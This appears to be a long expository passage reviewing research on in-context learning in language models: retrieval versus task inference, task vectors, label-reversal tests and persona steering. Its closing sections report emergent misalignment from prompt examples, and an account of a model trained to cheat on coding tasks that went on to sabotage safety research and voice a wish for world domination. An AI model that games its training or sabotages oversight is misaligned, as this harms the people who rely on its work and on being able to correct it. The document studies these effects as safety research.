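The weights depend partly on how informative each demonstration is. If the task is to capitalise words, a demonstration whose input already has a capital letter is ambiguous, because it also fits the rule "copy the word". A lower-case input rules out copying. In prompts with two ambiguous demonstrations for every clear one, the function-vector heads gave more attention to the clear ones. The difference was larger when each demonstration could draw on information from earlier ones. Bayes' rule has a similar effect, because an example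 that fits two tasks equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds between them unchanged.

Some heads supply only part of a task. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines prompts containing sums whose answers are all one too high. At the equals sign, several heads each write a different piece of the instruction to add one. The circuit resembles an ordinary induction circuit but passes on a function instead of a token.

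### Induction over roles

Induction can also operate on the role that a word plays in a pattern. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B two examples of a pattern and asked it to finish a third. In the ABA pattern, the examples might be "lamp river lamp" and "cloud spoon cloud", and the model would have to complete "brick violin" with "brick". In the ABB pattern, the answer would be "violin". The words were random, so associations from training were no help, but the model was right 95% of the time. Yang and colleagues found three stages:

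1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the words within each example and mark the last word with its role, such as "same as the first".
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use these marks to predict the role of the missing word.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads find the word with that role in the unfinished example and raise its probability.

To separate roles from words, the experiment used pairs of prompts. Corresponding examples in the two prompts ended with the same word, but that word matched the first position in one prompt and the second in the other. Transferring the outputs of the first two kinds of head between the prompts changed the role the model predicted. The separation was incomplete because these outputs also retained some information about the particular words.

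The heads' symbolic induction scores correlated strongly with their function-vector scores (0.82) but only weakly with their ordinary induction scores (0.13). For this task, the heads that encode the rule therefore seem to perform a kind of induction, applied to roles instead of words. In the final stage, the model retrieves a word from the prompt, and the inferred rule determines which one.

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, found the same three stages in three smaller models. Gemma 2 2B was right 17% of the time with one demonstration of the ABA pattern and 99% of the time with ten. Largely the same heads contributed to the answer in both cases, but some contributed up to eight times as much with ten demonstrations.

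Wessel then removed the demonstrations, leaving just two words to complete. Accuracy was 1%, and inserting an amplified function vector raised it to 86%. When Wessel also disabled the retrieval heads, accuracy fell to 13%. The vector therefore provides the rule, but the model needs other components to apply it. In this task, at least, demonstrations seem to activate a procedure that the model already has. The procedure is simple, since the model only has to choose which of two words to repeat.

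### The type of task and the specific pairings

In a classification task, a model has to recognise which labels are possible and work out which one fits each input. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for attention heads that specialise in each of these. They scored heads on how strongly their output pointed towards the set of possible labels, such as "positive" and "negative", and on how far it favoured the correct label over the rest. Different heads scored highly on each measure.

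Induction heads mostly helped with recognising the labels. On average, the top 10% of induction heads ranked in about the top 20% for recognising labels but only about the top 50% for choosing the correct one. This is a larger role than Yin and Steinhardt found for induction heads. The difference may come partly from the tasks, since in classification the possible answers usually appear in the demonstrations, where a head can copy them.

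*Task Schema and Binding* (Kim, 2025) argues for a similar division based on nine models, including one without attention. In one test, Kim replaced the output of a late perceptron layer at the query with the output from another prompt. The model kept all of the benefit of its demonstrations when both prompts paired names with sports, but only 0.9% when the other prompt paired names with foods. In a second test, Kim copied the entire running total from a prompt that paired Tim with basketball into one that paired Tim with tennis. Such transfers changed the specific answer 62% of the time.

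Kim concludes that models encode the type of task and the specific pairings separately. The first test supports this only weakly. Kim judged the type of task by the total probability of words in a category, so a late-layer vector that simply favours sports words would pass. The second test doesn't isolate the pairings, because the running total also contains the perceptron outputs that Kim associates with the type of task.

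### Familiar tasks as mixtures of task vectors

If a model is uncertain between several tasks, its activations should reflect that uncertainty. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, tested this in small transformers trained on tasks whose correct posterior they could calculate. In one setting, each sequence consisted of rolls of one of three biased dice. The others used linear regression and Markov chains, in which each token depends only on the one before.

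They defined the vector for a task, θₖ, as the average activation vector late in that task's sequences minus the average over all tasks. In the middle layers, the activation vector h at any point was approximately

h ≈ overall average + Σ βₖθₖ + vector for the current token

The weights βₖ are never negative and add up to one. With three tasks, the task vectors form the corners of a triangle. The activations start near the centre and move towards one corner as evidence accumulates, and the weights closely track the posterior. For the two urns in the previous section, the task vectors would be the two ends of a line. A single red ball gives the 70% urn a probability of 0.7, so the activations would lie 70% of the way along the line towards that urn's vector.

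When Yan and colleagues replaced the mixture's weights with random ones, the model's output moved close to the prediction that the new mixture implies. This did not happen when they assigned the tasks to the wrong corners of the same triangle. At least for these tasks, the models' activations encode something close to a posterior, which matching predictions alone could not establish.

### Novel tasks

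A triangle has only two dimensions, but describing every possible six-sided die takes five, because the die's six probabilities must sum to one. A model that handles new dice well therefore has to use directions in its activations beyond those two. Yan and colleagues prove a general version of this argument.

An experiment tested which directions models use by training them on three main tasks, which made up 90% of the data, and a varying number of minor tasks, which made up the rest. As the number of minor tasks grew, the models moved from the memorising predictor towards the generalising one, as in the earlier experiments, and their activations on novel tasks became nearly perpendicular to the triangle. These new directions encode statistics of the prompt, such as how often each face of the die has come up.

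Almost any two directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, so the angle alone means little. Yan and colleagues therefore suppressed each set of directions and measured how much the loss rose. The table gives this increase as a percentage of the benefit the model normally gets from context, so 100% means the whole benefit is gone.

| Setting | Task vectors suppressed: main tasks | Task vectors suppressed: novel tasks | Other directions suppressed: main tasks | Other directions suppressed: novel tasks |
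|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211.1% | 12.1% | 4.0% | 95.8% |
| Markov chains | 132.0% | 13.1% | 2.1% | 99.6% |
| Linear regression | 83.6% | −1.0% | 3.0% | 85.4% |

Suppressing each set of directions mainly affected its own kind of task, while suppressing random directions had little effect. A single model can therefore contain both predictors, one for recognising familiar tasks and one for learning new ones.

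### Where task vectors fail

A task vector is useful only if the activations settle into a stable summary of the task. Yan and colleagues found an exception with a bracket language, in which each sequence contained a string of 20 balanced brackets, such as "(()())…", scattered among random tokens. To predict the next bracket, a model has to take into account all the previous ones.

The activations never settled, and at points where a bracket had to match a distant one, the task and the last three brackets explained almost none of their variation. The number of brackets still open left 58% to 84% of the variation unexplained, while the entire sequence of brackets left only about 3%. An average over many such prompts would therefore describe none of them well. This limit seems to apply when the relevant history has no fixed length, because the same analysis worked on chains in which each token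 depended on up to ten earlier ones.

Yan and colleagues also checked 12 pretrained language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, using simple word tasks such as antonyms and translation into French. As demonstrations accumulated, activations moved towards the vector for the right task. When they changed the input words or the answers to create unnatural variants of the tasks, activations stayed nearly orthogonal to the task vectors. Gemma-3-4B was the one exception. They did not alter these models' activations, so it remains unknown whether the two sets of directions control behaviour as they do in the small transformers.

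They found a similar pattern for personas in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. As the number of statements by a character in the prompt rose from 0 to 128, the weight on that character's vector rose from one third to 0.95, with the rest shared between two other characters. This shows that the model accumulates evidence about the character, but not that it weighs the evidence correctly, because nobody can calculate the true posterior over characters in a pretrained model.

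## Behavioural tests that separate retrieval from inference

In behavioural tests, researchers write prompts for which similarity retrieval and task inference predict different answers, then check which answer the model gives. This is more direct than looking for a task vector in the model, because finding one doesn't show how much the model's answers depend on it. But both explanations are flexible, so a result often excludes only the simplest version of one of them.

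### The partial-exposure test

In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) designed a test based on experiments in human category learning. Each object has two features, but only one of them determines its label. The learner sees three of the four combinations and has to label the fourth.

| Object | Combination | Label |
|---|---|---|
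| Red square | AX | dax |
| Red circle | AW | dax |
| Blue circle | BW | fep |
| Blue square | BX | unknown |

Red objects are daxes whatever their shape, so a learner that infers a rule concludes that colour determines the label and answers "fep" for the blue square. The blue square has the same shape as one dax and the same colour as the fep, so a learner that compares whole objects chooses each label about half the time. People usually follow the rule and answer "fep".

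Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, gave this test to small transformers trained on artificial data. When the labels stayed the same throughout training, so that the model had to store them in its weights, it followed the rule. When the labels changed with every sequence, the model had to read them from its context, and it split its answers evenly, as similarity retrieval predicts. The prompts also contained examples with a third label, which a guessing model would have chosen too.

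Language models gave a different result. Chan and colleagues prompted them with words for colours and shapes, labelled with nonsense words. The model with 70 billion weights tended to favour colour anyway, so they compared its answers with its answers to control prompts in which neither feature was more informative. When one feature was more informative, the model relied on it more than it did in the controls, which means it was partly following a rule. This effect was weaker in a model with 7 billion weights and almost absent in one with 1 billion.

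The result for the largest model rules out retrieval with a fixed similarity measure that weights both features equally, but not retrieval with a measure that adapts to the prompt. If the model gives colour more weight because shape made no difference to the red objects' labels, the blue circle becomes the closest match and retrieval also gives "fep". But in that case the model has inferred which feature matters before retrieving anything.

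### Random labels

Retrieval predicts that a model given demonstrations with random labels will do no better than guessing, because an average of random labels carries no information about the right answer. Task inference predicts that the model can still do well if the inputs and the set of possible labels are enough to identify a familiar task, such as classifying film reviews.

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu et al., 2022) tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion weights on 26 datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations. Giving the demonstrations random labels lowered the scores of nearly all the models by no more than 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Two changes that remove clues to the task did more harm. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to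 16 points in most set-ups, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted labels directly.

These results show that label copying cannot fully explain few-shot accuracy on familiar tasks. Min and colleagues went further and suggested that models do not rely on the pairing of inputs with labels. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) later corrected this, reporting that the effect of correct labels varies with the set-up, including the prompt template's wording and the model's size.

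Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured the probability of the correct label as well as accuracy. When a model did better than guessing after seeing correctly labelled demonstrations, randomizing the labels almost always made its predictions worse. The largest model, LLaMA-2 70B, did worse with random labels on all nine tasks. On the film-review dataset SST2, its average log likelihood fell by 0.51, so the typical probability it gave the correct label was about 40% lower. Kossen and colleagues point out that Min and colleagues did not measure probabilities, used 16 demonstrations in most experiments, and tested only one model with more than 20 billion weights.

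Random labels also do more harm when the demonstrations resemble the query. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that random labels significantly reduced performance on almost every dataset when researchers chose demonstrations for their similarity to the query. Retrieval would produce this effect because the closest examples have the most influence. Task inference could too, since similar examples are often the best evidence of how a rule applies to the query.

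### Recognising a known task and learning a new one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish two abilities that demonstrations can draw on. Task recognition means identifying a task the model already knows, and task learning means picking up a new mapping from inputs to labels. They compared three kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Labels | Ability that can help |
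|---|---|---|
| Gold | Ordinary words, correctly assigned | Both |
| Random | Ordinary words, randomly assigned | Task recognition |
| Abstract | Numbers, letters or symbols, consistently assigned | Task learning |

Accuracy with random labels barely changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. Given eight demonstrations, even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, scored about 10 points above guessing. With abstract labels, small models gained little from extra demonstrations, but large ones kept improving. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models were as accurate with abstract labels as with ordinary correct ones.

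Kossen and colleagues tested task learning with data that no model could have seen in training. They asked LLaMA-2 models to identify the sender of private messages between two of the paper's authors. The models did significantly better than chance, which rules out the idea that in-context learning only selects from a list of known tasks.

However, task learning is different from task inference. A model could identify the sender by inferring each person's style, or by finding the most similar earlier message and copying its label. Tests with abstract labels can't show which method the model used, because they distinguish only new mappings from known ones, much as the comparison of memorising and generalising predictors does. Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that apparent task learning may be an advanced form of recognition, with the model connecting new symbols to concepts it already has.

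### Reversed labels

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels in the demonstrations, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative" and vice versa. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that adopted the reversed meanings would score below 50%.

When the example labels were reversed, small models hardly changed their answers, and even the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy against the original labels fell only to about the level of guessing. The accuracy of a later OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, which means it usually followed the reversed labels. The accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%.

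Retrieval predicts reversed answers from models of every size, so it can't be the only mechanism in the small models, which resist the reversal. Task inference can explain this resistance as the effect of a strong prior. Suppose a model starts with odds of a million to one in favour of the ordinary meanings, and each reversed example is nine times as likely if the meanings are reversed. After six examples, the ordinary meanings are still nearly twice as probable as the reversed ones. After seven, the reversed meanings are almost five times as probable. But a model that combines a label copied from the examples with an answer from its weights could show the same resistance. The results for large models do not separate retrieval from inference, because both predict reversed answers.

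Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 90.4% on film reviews without examples and 47.4% after eight examples with reversed labels. The paper concludes that few-shot prompts cannot override the meanings of labels in models of this size. Its main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero, but this measure counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one. No answer can match both, so the rate is always zero. Llama's accuracy shows that it followed the reversed labels about half the time, and more examples might have changed that proportion. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models with as few as 1.2 billion weights learned reversed labels on contextual-understanding tasks and improved with more examples.

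### Demonstrations with only one label

In *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026), all eight demonstrations had the same label, such as "cat", but the query had a different correct answer, such as "dog". Six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters were right at most 12% of the time. Liu interprets this as retrieval from the set of demonstrated labels, but acknowledges that a Bayesian predictor could also infer a task in which the answer is always "cat".

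Even detailed results can be hard to use to separate the two explanations. Qwen3-8B was right 42% of the time when one of the eight labels was "dog", but never when all eight were "cat". Inference and retrieval both explain this difference, since one "dog" label shows that the answer isn't always "cat", and averaging eight "cat" labels gives "dog" no probability.

Liu also tried labels drawn from five nonsense words. Models gave these words 42% to 67% of the total probability and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu argues that a Bayesian predictor should have treated varied nonsense as uninformative. But such a predictor could reasonably infer that the task is to answer with one of those words, so this experiment doesn't rule out either explanation.

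### Learning numerical functions

*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters predict the outputs of unfamiliar functions from up to 49 noisy examples. It compared the models with two standard methods. The nearest-neighbour rule copies the output of the closest example. Gaussian-process regression starts with a prior over functions, including how smooth they are likely to be, and combines it with the examples to calculate the best prediction.

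The models' errors were well below the expected error of the nearest-neighbour rule and generally approached those of the Gaussian process. This excludes copying from a single neighbour, but copying is easy to beat when outputs are noisy. Even if the closest example had the same input as the query, copying its output would give an average error about 1.4 times that of a predictor that used the true function, because the copied output has its own noise. The experiment doesn't exclude averaging several neighbours, which would remove some of that noise.

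Performance close to that of a Gaussian process does not show that the models infer a rule. The mean prediction of a Gaussian process has the same form as kernel ridge regression, which is compatible with both retrieval and inference. Dasgupta and colleagues use Gaussian processes as their standard case of a learner that generalises by similarity.

### Resuming an interrupted sequence

Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) found evidence of two mechanisms in one small transformer (*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*). They trained it on sequences of vectors, where each sequence had its own hidden rule for rotating one vector into the next. The input switched between sequences, and a symbol before each segment identified the sequence that was starting or resuming. When a sequence resumed, the model could use the symbol to look up the earlier segment, or ignore the symbol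 and infer the rule from the new vectors.

The researchers put the wrong symbol before a resumed sequence. The model's first prediction followed the wrong symbol, but its later predictions were almost as accurate as usual. They then made every sequence resume at the same vector, which gave no clue to the rule. The model predicted this vector correctly but failed on the next one, although the symbol provided all the information it needed. With two sequences, the squared error on that second prediction was near 1.0, compared with about 0.01 in the ordinary test.

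Neither looking up the symbol nor inferring the rule from the vectors can therefore explain all the predictions. The researchers also found separate circuits for the first and second predictions. These mechanisms correspond only loosely to retrieval and inference, since a model that looks up the symbol still has to apply the right rotation to the last vector. The later predictions also differed from an ideal Bayesian's, because the model still made large errors after a second vector had made the rule clear.

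Daniels and colleagues report a similar difference in the language model OLMo. During training, the model learned to continue a translation before it learned to produce its first token correctly.

### Forcing a model to infer the task

An average of examples can't extrapolate, so retrieval could explain why in-context learning fails on unusual inputs. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* by building a transformer whose query could not attend to the demonstrations. One network compressed the demonstrations into a short vector, and another answered the query from that vector alone.

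This model handled unfamiliar cases no better than an ordinary transformer on tasks that included linear regression, visual puzzles and gene data, though it should have done better if retrieval caused the failures. Yet on most tasks the short vector contained the correct hidden variable, such as the coefficients of a linear rule. When Mittal and colleagues replaced the second network with the true formula for applying the hidden variable, performance on unfamiliar cases improved greatly on most of the tasks they tried.

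The failures therefore came mainly from applying the task rather than inferring it, so poor extrapolation is not good evidence of retrieval. The experiment does not show which method an ordinary transformer uses, because it used an architecture altered to prevent direct comparison with the examples.

### Recovering the parts of a concept

In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) tested whether models could state the rules behind their answers. Each item had seven or eight attributes, each set to low, medium or high, and a hidden rule about a few of them determined the label. For example, the rule might require one attribute to be high and another to be low. The models saw 100 or 200 labelled items, enough to identify the rule uniquely.

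Four instruction-tuned models with 24 to 72 billion parameters labelled new items with 67% to 83% accuracy. When the researchers applied the models' stated rules to the same items, accuracy was only 50% to 63%. The models never listed exactly the right attributes and usually named nearly all of them. For rules that required either all of their conditions or any one of them, the models stated a fully correct rule at least 81% of the time when the researchers supplied the relevant attributes and their permitted values. Adding one wrong value per attribute lowered the success rate in 11 of 12 comparisons.

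If the models had answered by applying a rule they could put into words, the rules they stated should have been as accurate as their answers. The results rule out that version of task inference, but a model could still have an internal estimate of the task that it can't report. That estimate would have to be incomplete, because the correct rule would have labelled every item correctly. Retrieval from similar items could also produce the models' moderate accuracy.

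### What decides the mode

Larger models are more sensitive to the pairing of inputs with labels. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) offers a theoretical explanation: small models focus on the most important features, while larger ones cover more features and are therefore more easily distracted by noise. But when Chan and colleagues enlarged their transformers trained on artificial data, the models did not become more rule-based.

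After training on sequences that required a rule, the small transformer also followed rules from context in new sequences. Chan and colleagues suggest that natural language provides similar training, which only larger models can exploit. Instruction tuning made PaLM better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", but the tuned models never scored below chance when the labels were reversed. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that task recognition and task learning compete during pre-training, and that stronger competition goes with worse few-shot performance.

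Training can also teach a model to state a rule but not to use it. When Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model only to state rules, it recovered 96% of them, but the accuracy of its direct predictions fell to chance. Training on both tasks raised recovery to 97% and prediction accuracy to 98%.

How many examples a model needs depends partly on how familiar the task is. In a simulation, *Towards the Effect of Examples on In-Context Learning* (2024) gave a transformer examples that contradicted its training. With few examples, the model relied mainly on its earlier knowledge, but its accuracy rose to about 87% with 20. Language models do not always override their earlier knowledge this way. Kossen and colleagues found that performance levelled off when the demonstrated labels opposed a model's existing preferences, and that examples closer to the query had more influence. *Fine-Tuned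 In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) likewise reports that prompting alone performed badly with reversed labels, while fine-tuning on prompts that contained examples worked much better.

Reversed labels are especially hard to learn because they give familiar words the opposite meaning. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model needed substantially more examples to reverse sentiment labels than to adopt a persona.

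## Steering a model's persona with examples and with activations

A persona is a character, with traits and aims, that a language model can enact. A developer can move a model towards a persona by putting examples of the persona's behaviour in the prompt or by adding a vector to the model's activations. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues propose in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* that both methods change the log odds of the persona. They call these log odds the model's belief in the persona and estimate them from the model's answers.

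### Building a steering vector

Bigelow and colleagues built their steering vectors from a contrast, in three steps:

1. Pair each question with the answer that the persona would give and, in a second set, with the opposite answer.
2. Run the model on every pair and record the activation vector at the last token in one chosen layer.
3. Average the vectors in each set and subtract the second average from the first.

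The result, d, is the steering vector. To steer the model, the researchers add m × d to the running total in that layer, where m is the steering strength. A positive m steers the model towards the persona, and a negative m steers it away. For example, if each vector had only two numbers, subtracting an average of (1, 2) from an average of (3, 1) would give d = (2, −1). Steering with m = 0.5 would then change an activation of (0, 4) to (1, 3.5).

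The subtraction removes whatever the two sets have in common, such as the wording of the questions. Steering worked best in layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, layer 14 of Qwen-2.5-7B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and steering in many other layers had no clear effect.

### One equation for prompts and steering

Taking logarithms turns the odds form of Bayes' rule into a sum, to which Bigelow and colleagues add a term for steering:

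log odds of the persona = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

N is the number of examples in the prompt, all consistent with the persona. The constant b is the prior log odds, which are negative for a persona the model rarely adopts unprompted. The constant γ sets the strength of the evidence, α makes later examples count for less than earlier ones, and a converts steering strength into log odds. The probability of an answer that fits the persona is 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)).

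The steering term assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. If the dot product of the activations with some fixed vector w gives the log odds of the persona, up to a constant, then adding m × d to the activations changes the log odds by m × (w · d), whatever the prompt contains. Bigelow and colleagues therefore describe steering as a change to the prior. That description is partly a matter of interpretation, because a fixed amount of extra evidence would have the same effect.

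Suppose b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so the examples contribute √N. The table gives the probability of a persona-consistent answer for three values of the steering term a·m.

| Examples | Steering term −2 | No steering | Steering term +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 16 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

Without steering, the persona becomes the more probable of the two after 36 examples. A steering term of +2 moves the switch to 16 examples, and −2 moves it to 64. In general, the switch comes at

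N* = (−(a·m + b) / γ)^(1/(1−α))

The same steering term can change the probability by very different amounts, depending on how many examples the prompt contains. With no examples, a term of +2 raises the probability from 0.2% to 1.8%, so a developer who tested only short prompts might conclude that it was harmless. With 36 examples, it raises the probability from 50% to 88%. Bigelow and colleagues describe such changes as sudden, though in this example the unsteered model takes 48 more examples to go from 12% to 88%. The change looks more abrupt on a logarithmic axis, which compresses large numbers of examples.

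### How well the equation fits

The main tests used five collections of 1,000 questions, each asking whether the model would say a particular statement. The collections covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The persona would answer Yes to half of the statements and No to the other half. The examples appeared as earlier exchanges between a user and the assistant. For each of 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 examples, the researchers averaged the model's probabilities over 100 random prompts.

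They then left out about three neighbouring steering strengths at a time, fitted the four constants to the rest, and predicted the averages at the strengths left out. The table gives the correlation between these predictions and the models' actual probabilities.

| Test | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Five personas, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 |
| Five personas, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 |
| Five personas, Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 |
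| Larger model, Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 |
| Traits with a high prior, such as interest in science | 0.87 |
| Reversed sentiment labels | 0.96 |

The 70-billion-parameter model adopted the personas after only a few examples. For the five personas in Llama-3.1-8B, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.97.

These correlations are weaker evidence for the equation than they seem. The fit always included every prompt length, so the correlations test whether the equation can fill in missing steering strengths, not whether it can predict the effect of 128 examples from the effect of eight. Many S-shaped curves would also correlate strongly with data that run from nearly 0 to nearly 1. The equation describes averages over 100 prompts, so a smooth curve could hide abrupt switches that happen at different points for different prompts. The more informative result is that the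 two effects add together, with a single value of a describing steering at every prompt length.

The equation holds only over a limited range of steering strengths. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect of steering was regular between −3 and 3 for the first three personas, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. At much higher strengths, the probability of a persona-consistent answer moved towards 50%, even with long prompts. Steering had no clear effect in another model, phi-4-mini-instruct.

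Prompts and steering may not push along one fixed direction. When Bigelow and colleagues built vectors from prompts that already contained examples, the direction changed sharply after the first example. At equal length, these vectors also had a weaker effect than the one built from a single question, and the researchers have no explanation for this. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats a prompt as a form of steering whose strength varies from token to token, whereas ordinary steering uses a constant strength. A test that scores a single Yes or No would reveal little of that difference.

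### Why later examples count for less

If the examples were independent, the exponent α would be zero and each example would add the same amount to the log odds, as each red ball did in the urn example. With b = −6 and γ = 1, the switch would then come at six examples, instead of the 36 needed when α = 0.5. With α = 0.5, the first example adds 1 to the log odds and the thirty-sixth adds only about 0.08.

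Bigelow and colleagues get this slowdown from an added assumption rather than from Bayes' rule. They assume that the loss on each successive example falls as a power law, which other researchers had observed in language models, and add up the losses. Wurgaft and colleagues had used the same step to discount successive updates during training. The exponent builds an observed learning curve into the Bayesian equation, so the good fit is only weak evidence that the model weighs each example correctly.

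One possible justification is that the examples overlap. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) fitted a similar curve to Llama-3.1-8B on a different task and attributed the exponent to diminishing returns from correlated observations. This would make sense for personas, since thirty statements about exploiting people largely repeat the same information about the speaker. An ideal Bayesian would discount the repetition too. If this is the reason, a more varied set of statements should give a smaller α, but Bigelow and colleagues did not test that.

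*Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) suggests instead that models systematically discount earlier evidence, each by its own stable factor. The two explanations differ for long prompts, because a total that grows as √N has no upper limit, while a discounted total does. For example, if the model reduces its accumulated evidence by 20% before each new example adds 1 to the log odds, the total can never exceed 5, so a persona with b = −6 would never take over.

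Kowalyshyn and colleagues also used their task to look for retrieval and inference in the same model. Each prompt was a sequence of words from a random walk over a hidden map, either a grid or a ring, and the model had to predict a neighbouring word. When prompts mixed the two maps equally, the activations encoded both in separate directions. Adding the difference between grid and ring activations to ring prompts moved the predictions about 45% of the way towards the grid, while adding random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

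Replacing the final token's activations in the ring prompt with those from a grid prompt even made the model favour steps that the ring prompt had never contained. However, the grid prompt could have contained those steps, so the new activations may have carried information copied from it. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that inference and induction circuits probably work in parallel, but they acknowledge that induction heads alone could explain the results.

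### Could the persona tests be solved by copying?

The persona's answers were half Yes and half No, so a model that repeated the most common answer in the prompt would match the persona only about half the time. The results therefore rule out that kind of copying, but not retrieval of similar statements. For example, a prompt might pair a statement about using people to get ahead with Yes, and one about feeling guilty after a lie with No. A new statement about exploiting a colleague resembles the first, and one about regretting an insult resembles the second. A model that copied the answer from the most similar statement would match the persona both times.

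Retrieval could also produce the rising curve, because a larger set of examples is more likely to contain a close match. The effect of steering does not rule out retrieval either, because a model could combine a retrieved answer with its default tendency, and steering could shift that default. A better test would use new statements for which the persona's answer differs from the answer to the nearest example.

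### Bad examples that affect unrelated answers

Another way to separate the explanations is to give examples on one subject and ask questions about another. If the model infers a character from the examples, they can affect its answers on both subjects, as with the curt birthday poem. Researchers first found a harmful version of this effect, called emergent misalignment, after fine-tuning. A model adapted to a narrow set of bad examples gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. In an early attempt to produce emergent misalignment with a prompt, GPT-4o showed no such effect after up to 256 examples of insecure code.

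In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) tested other subjects and models. They gave 11 models 16 examples of bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. They then asked open-ended questions from a set of 48, leaving out any on the same subject as the examples. GPT-4o graded the answers and counted an answer as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment with human values. In a check of 136 answers, the grader agreed with human judges at least 91% of the time, and its errors were usually misaligned answers that it missed.

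In a second experiment, nine of the models saw false statements that contained no harmful advice, such as the claim that London gets much more rain than New York. The table gives the share of misaligned answers for seven of the models.

| Model | After harmful advice | After false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.4% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 15.9% |
| Grok 4 | 6.4% | 7.7% |
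| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.6% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3 Max | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Instruct | 0% | 0% |

When the prompt had no examples, the grader marked only one answer as misaligned, Gemini 3 Pro's unfriendly but legal advice on keeping a neighbour off a lawn. When the prompt included two false statements, one about bulls and the colour red and one about how much of the brain people use, the same model recommended gambling as a way to make money quickly. Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking gave misaligned answers more often as the number of examples rose from 2 to 32. Larger models were more susceptible than smaller ones in five of nine comparisons and less susceptible in one.

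Mixing true statements into the prompt greatly reduced the effect. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from 24.2% to 7.9% when a quarter of the statements were true, and to 1.6% when half were. If the model had picked one example at random and imitated its reliability, the rate would have been about 12% when half were true. Bayes' rule predicts a steeper fall if true statements count as evidence against an unreliable character, but any mechanism with a threshold could also produce one.

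The earlier failure with GPT-4o is consistent with these results. Afonin and colleagues also found that insecure code had no effect on the two Gemini and two Qwen models they tested with it, even with 64 examples. They suggest this is because code is too different in form from the questions. Qwen3 Max, for instance, answered a request for help with a hangover by writing a Python program. GPT-4o was not among their 11 models, so we don't know whether bad advice would affect it.

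### Persona selection and the conflict with safety

Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment with the persona selection model. In this account, pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, because predicting a story or a forum discussion requires predicting what the people in it will say. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant. Each training example acts as evidence about that character, so training on wrong answers to medical questions makes it more likely that the Assistant is malicious or sarcastic. Either trait would affect its answers on other subjects. Post-training leaves a distribution over possible Assistants, which a prompt can shift further.

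Much of the evidence comes from training. Marks and colleagues recount Anthropic's finding that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Steering provides more direct support. Some directions in a model's activations are active on text in which people are sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic, and adding those directions makes the Assistant behave the same way.

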